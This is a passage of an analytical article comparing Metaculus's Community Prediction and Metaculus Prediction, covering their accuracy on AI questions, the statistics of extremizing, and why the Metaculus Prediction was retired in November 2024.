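The evidence best supports two explanations. First, the crowd became less cautious, so extremizing had less to correct. By Metaculus's calibration measure, forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident from 2020 to late 2021. Second, the advantage of more elaborate pooling shrank. Across 856 questions, the mean of log odds had a Brier score of 0.116 and the median 0.121, but on the latest 330 questions the scores were 0.090 and 0.091.

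The CP was also hard to beat to begin with. In Sevilla's test, its recency weights improved the forecast more than extremizing did, and its large crowds cancelled much of the noise that performance weighting would otherwise have reduced. The employee's study supports this, since neither selecting the best forecasters nor dropping the worst improved on the CP.

Other explanations are plausible but untested. The MP may have kept extremizing too strongly after the crowd's calibration improved. Forecasters who can see the CP probably share too much evidence for strong extremizing to work, but none of these tests measured how much they shared. The reputation score may also have been a poor guide to skill. Forecasters who joined a question late usually earned fewer points, so their scores could fall even when their forecasts were good.

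It is also unclear which part of the MP produced its gain. Sevilla's formula matched the MP's Brier score without using track records, which suggests that performance weighting added little on binary questions. A direct test would be to run the MP on the same questions once without its weights and once without extremizing. The Metaculus employee listed separating these effects as future work.

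## Forecasts about AI, and the retirement in November 2024

The two aggregates differed more on questions about AI than across the whole site. The main evidence is *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which Metaculus published on 30 May 2023. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred collected the resolved questions in four AI categories. They found 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. The subjects included AI capabilities, funding for laboratories, legislation, export bans and hardware. Metaculus averaged each score over the time the question was open, and lower scores are better in both columns.

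| Forecast | Brier score, binary | CRPS, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| CP | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| MP | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Both aggregates beat the baseline on binary questions, where it is a constant 50%, and on continuous ones, where it is a flat distribution. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction on binary questions and slightly worse on continuous ones, the reverse of the site-wide pattern from July 2018 to 2021.

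Metaculus also concluded that its forecasters did better on continuous AI questions than on binary ones. The CP's CRPS was 44% below the baseline, while its Brier score was only 17% below. But a flat distribution is easy to beat on CRPS, because the score averages over many thresholds that are easy to forecast. Almost anyone can predict that a figure will not land near the far end of the range.

### The claim that the CP was near chance

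The analysis was a response to a claim that the CP had performed "near chance" on AI. The claim was based on a Brier score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. Metaculus objected that this figure covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and reported a score of 0.207 on all 64 questions.

The figure came from the category "Artificial intelligence", which contained most of the resolved AI questions (46 of 64), according to the April 2023 post *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*. The Community Prediction scored 0.234 on those 46 and 0.210 on the full set, so the other 18 must have averaged about 0.15. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.175 in the same category, so the charge never fairly described it.

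Metaculus also argued that 0.207 can be a respectable score on hard questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. To see how much luck could move the average score, Metaculus repeatedly simulated the 64 questions, letting each one resolve Yes with a probability equal to its average CP. This made the CP perfectly calibrated, yet it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

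The simulation shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but forecasts can be well calibrated without being better than chance. Someone who says 50% before every coin flip is perfectly calibrated but has no useful information about how the coin will land.

A more direct check is to assume the outcomes were coin flips, unrelated to the forecasts. If the forecasts were typically a distance d from 50%, the CP's expected score would be 0.25 + d², with a standard error of d/8 over 64 questions. A score of 0.207 is then at least 3.3 standard errors better than expected, whatever the value of d. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, unless the questions were closely related. If they came in groups of four, and the CP was always either right on all four or wrong on all four, the minimum margin would be about 1.7 standard errors.

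So the CP probably contained a little information about AI. A forecaster who gave the right answer 54.5% every time would match its score, and one who gave it 57.3% would match the MP's. The April post makes a similar conversion and adds that replacing 50% with 54% rarely changes a decision. That is a fair point about the average, but a mixture of useful forecasts and confident mistakes can produce the same average.

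### What 64 questions can show

The MP's lead of 0.025 on binary AI questions was about five times its lead on all subjects in April 2023. The April post gives a larger lead on AI questions, 0.050, with the MP at 0.160 and the CP at 0.210. Like the other analysis, it covers 64 AI questions and averages over all times. The two analyses used slightly different lists of categories, and neither explains why the MP's score differs so much between them when the CP's barely does.

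A few questions account for much of the larger gap. The post breaks out two series of seven questions each.

| Questions | Number | CP Brier | MP Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| All AI categories | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

If no question belongs to both series, these 14 questions account for about 60% of the MP's total lead. The gap on the remaining 50 is 0.025.

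The ambiguity series also seems to have had no surprising results. The post scored two mechanical rules as benchmarks. The first holds its forecast at roughly the share of earlier questions in the same categories that resolved Yes. The second starts from that probability and moves in a straight line to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. When a question resolves in the direction the second rule moves, that rule's average score is exactly a third of the first's. The two rules scored 0.144 and 0.048 in the ambiguity series, so all seven questions must have resolved the way the base rate favoured. The MP scored 0.051, no better than the second rule, which used no knowledge of AI. On the 56 AI questions where the second rule could be tested, it scored 0.285, worse than always predicting 50%.

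A few different outcomes could also have erased the MP's lead in the May analysis. An average gap of 0.025 over 64 questions totals 1.6 points. On a question where the CP is at 70% and the MP at 90%, the MP gains 0.08 on the CP if the event happens and loses 0.32 if it does not. Changing the outcome therefore moves the total by 0.40, and four such changes would have eliminated the lead.

A paired test gives a similar result. Under the same assumptions about spread and correlation as for the whole site, the MP's lead is between 1.6 and 3.2 standard errors, and less if the questions were related. The evidence favours the MP on binary AI questions, but 64 questions are too few to establish the size of its advantage or to show that it would have lasted.

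The MP's lead over the CP may have been largest early in a question's life. A tenth of the way through, the MP scored 0.182 and the CP 0.226. The track-record page showed a much wider gap a year before resolution, with the MP at 0.107 and the CP at 0.254, but only 13 AI questions had been open that long.

### Overconfidence on continuous questions

In the comments under Metaculus's analysis, a reader misinterpreted the log scores for continuous AI questions, which were 0.969 for the CP and 0.842 for the MP. The reader at first thought the CP was worse, because lower is better for the Brier score and CRPS. A staff member replied that higher is better for the log score on the track-record page. The CP was therefore ahead, and the reader corrected the comment.

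The staff member considered the two aggregates roughly equal on CRPS and explained why they differed on the log score. On the continuous AI questions with the worst scores, the CP had been overconfident, and extremizing made this worse. For a number or date, extremizing narrows the distribution, which puts even less probability on answers far from the centre.

Suppose a question has a range from 0 to 100 and the community's forecast is a bell curve centred on 40, with a standard deviation of 10. An extremized version has the same centre and a standard deviation of 7. With the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are as follows.

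| True answer | CRPS, original | CRPS, narrowed | Log score, original | Log score, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
| 60 | 0.145 | 0.161 | −0.62 | −2.34 |

Narrowing the forecast improves the CRPS by 0.007 if the answer is 40 and worsens it by 0.015 if the answer is 60, so one miss cancels the gain from about two direct hits. The log score improves by 0.36 or worsens by 1.72, so one miss cancels the gain from nearly five. The original forecast already scored poorly when the answer was 60, and the CRPS can worsen much less from there than the log score can.

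Almost any forecaster would seem overconfident if judged only on their worst questions. The staff member anticipated this and cited the calibration chart for continuous AI questions as broader evidence. If that reading is right, the MP's record on AI was mixed because the crowd was too cautious about whether things would happen and too sure about numbers and dates, so making its forecasts more confident helped on binary questions and hurt on continuous ones. The staff member explained only the result on continuous questions, and the explanation for binary questions is inferred from the scores.

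Another commenter pointed out that Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself and asked for the data and code. The staff member directed them to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger unfinished project.

### Which aggregate the AGI dates came from

Many people know Metaculus through its forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the AGI question one of the company's most cited and displays news articles that quote it. Because Metaculus hid the MP on open questions, the dates that journalists quoted almost always came from the CP.

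Readers probably lost little by this. "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" is a continuous question, and on resolved continuous questions about AI the Community Prediction did as well as the Metaculus Prediction or better. Extremizing the forecast would also have narrowed its range of dates, and the ranges already seem to have been too narrow.

However, the resolved questions are only a loose guide to an AGI date. Metaculus warned that good forecasts across its AI categories do not guarantee a good forecast on any particular question, and that a basic mistake about something like access to hardware could affect the forecast date of AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while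 AI experts underestimated it less. If a whole crowd shares an error like that, reweighting its members or narrowing their combined forecast will not correct it.

### The rewrite and the deprecation

Metaculus retired the MP just after rebuilding its website. In June 2024 its chief executive, Deger Turan, announced in *Open Sourcing Metaculus* (2024) that the site's code would become public. The company had hesitated to do this, partly because of concerns that some forecasters might game the system. Turan promised more accurate aggregates and invited researchers to test their own aggregation algorithms on Metaculus data.

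The MP remained through the first stage of the change. Before the rewritten site launched, *Updates to Metaculus API*, by christian, explained to programmers how the data they could request would be reorganised. The two aggregates, which had separate entries in the old format, would both move under the heading "aggregations", and the CP would be renamed "recency_weighted". Metaculus announced the new, open-source site on 7 October 2024 in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source*.

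The Metaculus FAQ lists the MP as deprecated since November 2024, though people can still look up its past forecasts in the Aggregation Explorer. Neither the FAQ nor the company's review of the period, published in February (Metaculus, 2025), gives a reason for the decision. The review does cover the rewrite, the open-source code and many new features.

The closest thing to an explanation is *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a post by Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus that does not mention the MP by name. Chevalier wrote it when the new site was nearly complete, and said that the rewrite had "cut or simplified" some less-used features. The plans included a new aggregation method that would be "simple, legible, accurate, and robust to manipulation and noise". Chevalier also argued that people need to understand where a forecast comes from to use it well.

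Any explanation of the motive is therefore an inference, but the MP fitted these aims badly. Few people could see it while a question was open, so it was probably one of the less-used features. It was also complex and hard to understand, since Metaculus had never published its formula. If Metaculus made its code public, it would have to either keep the model private on an otherwise open site or publish it and let forecasters study how to gain more weight. Maintaining the MP also brought little benefit, because its overall lead over the CP was narrow.

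There is less reason to think Metaculus had stopped valuing track records. In the same post, Chevalier proposed asking forecasters about causes and effects that nobody could ever verify, and said that such questions would still benefit from the site's aggregation algorithms, "including giving more weight to better forecasters". Metaculus may have dropped this particular model while still wanting to weight forecasters by performance.

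### How Metaculus combines forecasts now

The CP remains the site's main forecast and still weights forecasts by their order. The biggest change is that forecasters can now withdraw, which removes their forecast from the CP from that moment on without changing the CP's past values. In the FAQ's example, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the CP is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the CP falls to 50%, halfway between the other two forecasts.

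By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. The site sends a reminder first, and forecasters can change the percentage in their settings. This reduces the old problem of stale forecasts, but it helps less on long questions. A forecast lasts ten days on a question open for 100 days, but two years on one open for 20 years. In a fast-moving field such as AI, a two-year-old forecast may be badly out of date.

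Metaculus now uses track records to choose forecasters rather than to weight their forecasts. It employs Pro Forecasters on projects for outside partners, selecting them mainly from those with the best records on the site. They need at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and forecasts in several subject areas. The selection formula gives the most weight to the Peer score but also includes accuracy relative to a fixed baseline and the quality of comments. Eight of these forecasters worked on a respiratory disease tournament for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2024–25. The earlier finding that small groups of top forecasters did not clearly beat the full CP applies only partly to Pros, because stale forecasts had held those groups back and Pros forecast regularly. Partners are also paying for written reasoning, which a weighted average cannot provide.

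Other aggregates still exist in the Metaculus API. A guide to the API lists four: the recency-weighted default, an unweighted version, the MP, and a "single aggregation" that it describes only as a beta version for administrators. It is unclear whether that is the new method Chevalier had in mind. The guide also explains how to download the forecasts on a question, so researchers can try other ways of combining them.

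Metaculus now bases its accuracy claims on the CP alone. *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the CP finished in the 99.5th percentile of Scott Alexander's annual prediction contest in 2023 and in the 97.7th in 2024. It also reports that the CP beat real-money prediction markets and the polling site FiveThirtyEight on the 2022 US midterm elections, and beat CDC experts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Metaculus, events it gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time.

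Metaculus picked these results to promote its forecasts, and most of them compare the CP with individuals or other organisations. A good median should beat nearly every individual. In a contest with 2,000 entrants, the two percentiles would leave about 10 and 46 people ahead of the CP, some of them through luck. None of the results shows how the CP would have done against a better way of combining the same forecasts, a comparison the MP used to provide.

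The CP also excludes bots by default. When Metaculus began its contests for AI forecasters in 2024, the goal was for bots to match the best humans. In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's own tournaments, as an example. The default CP therefore leaves out some of the most accurate forecasters.
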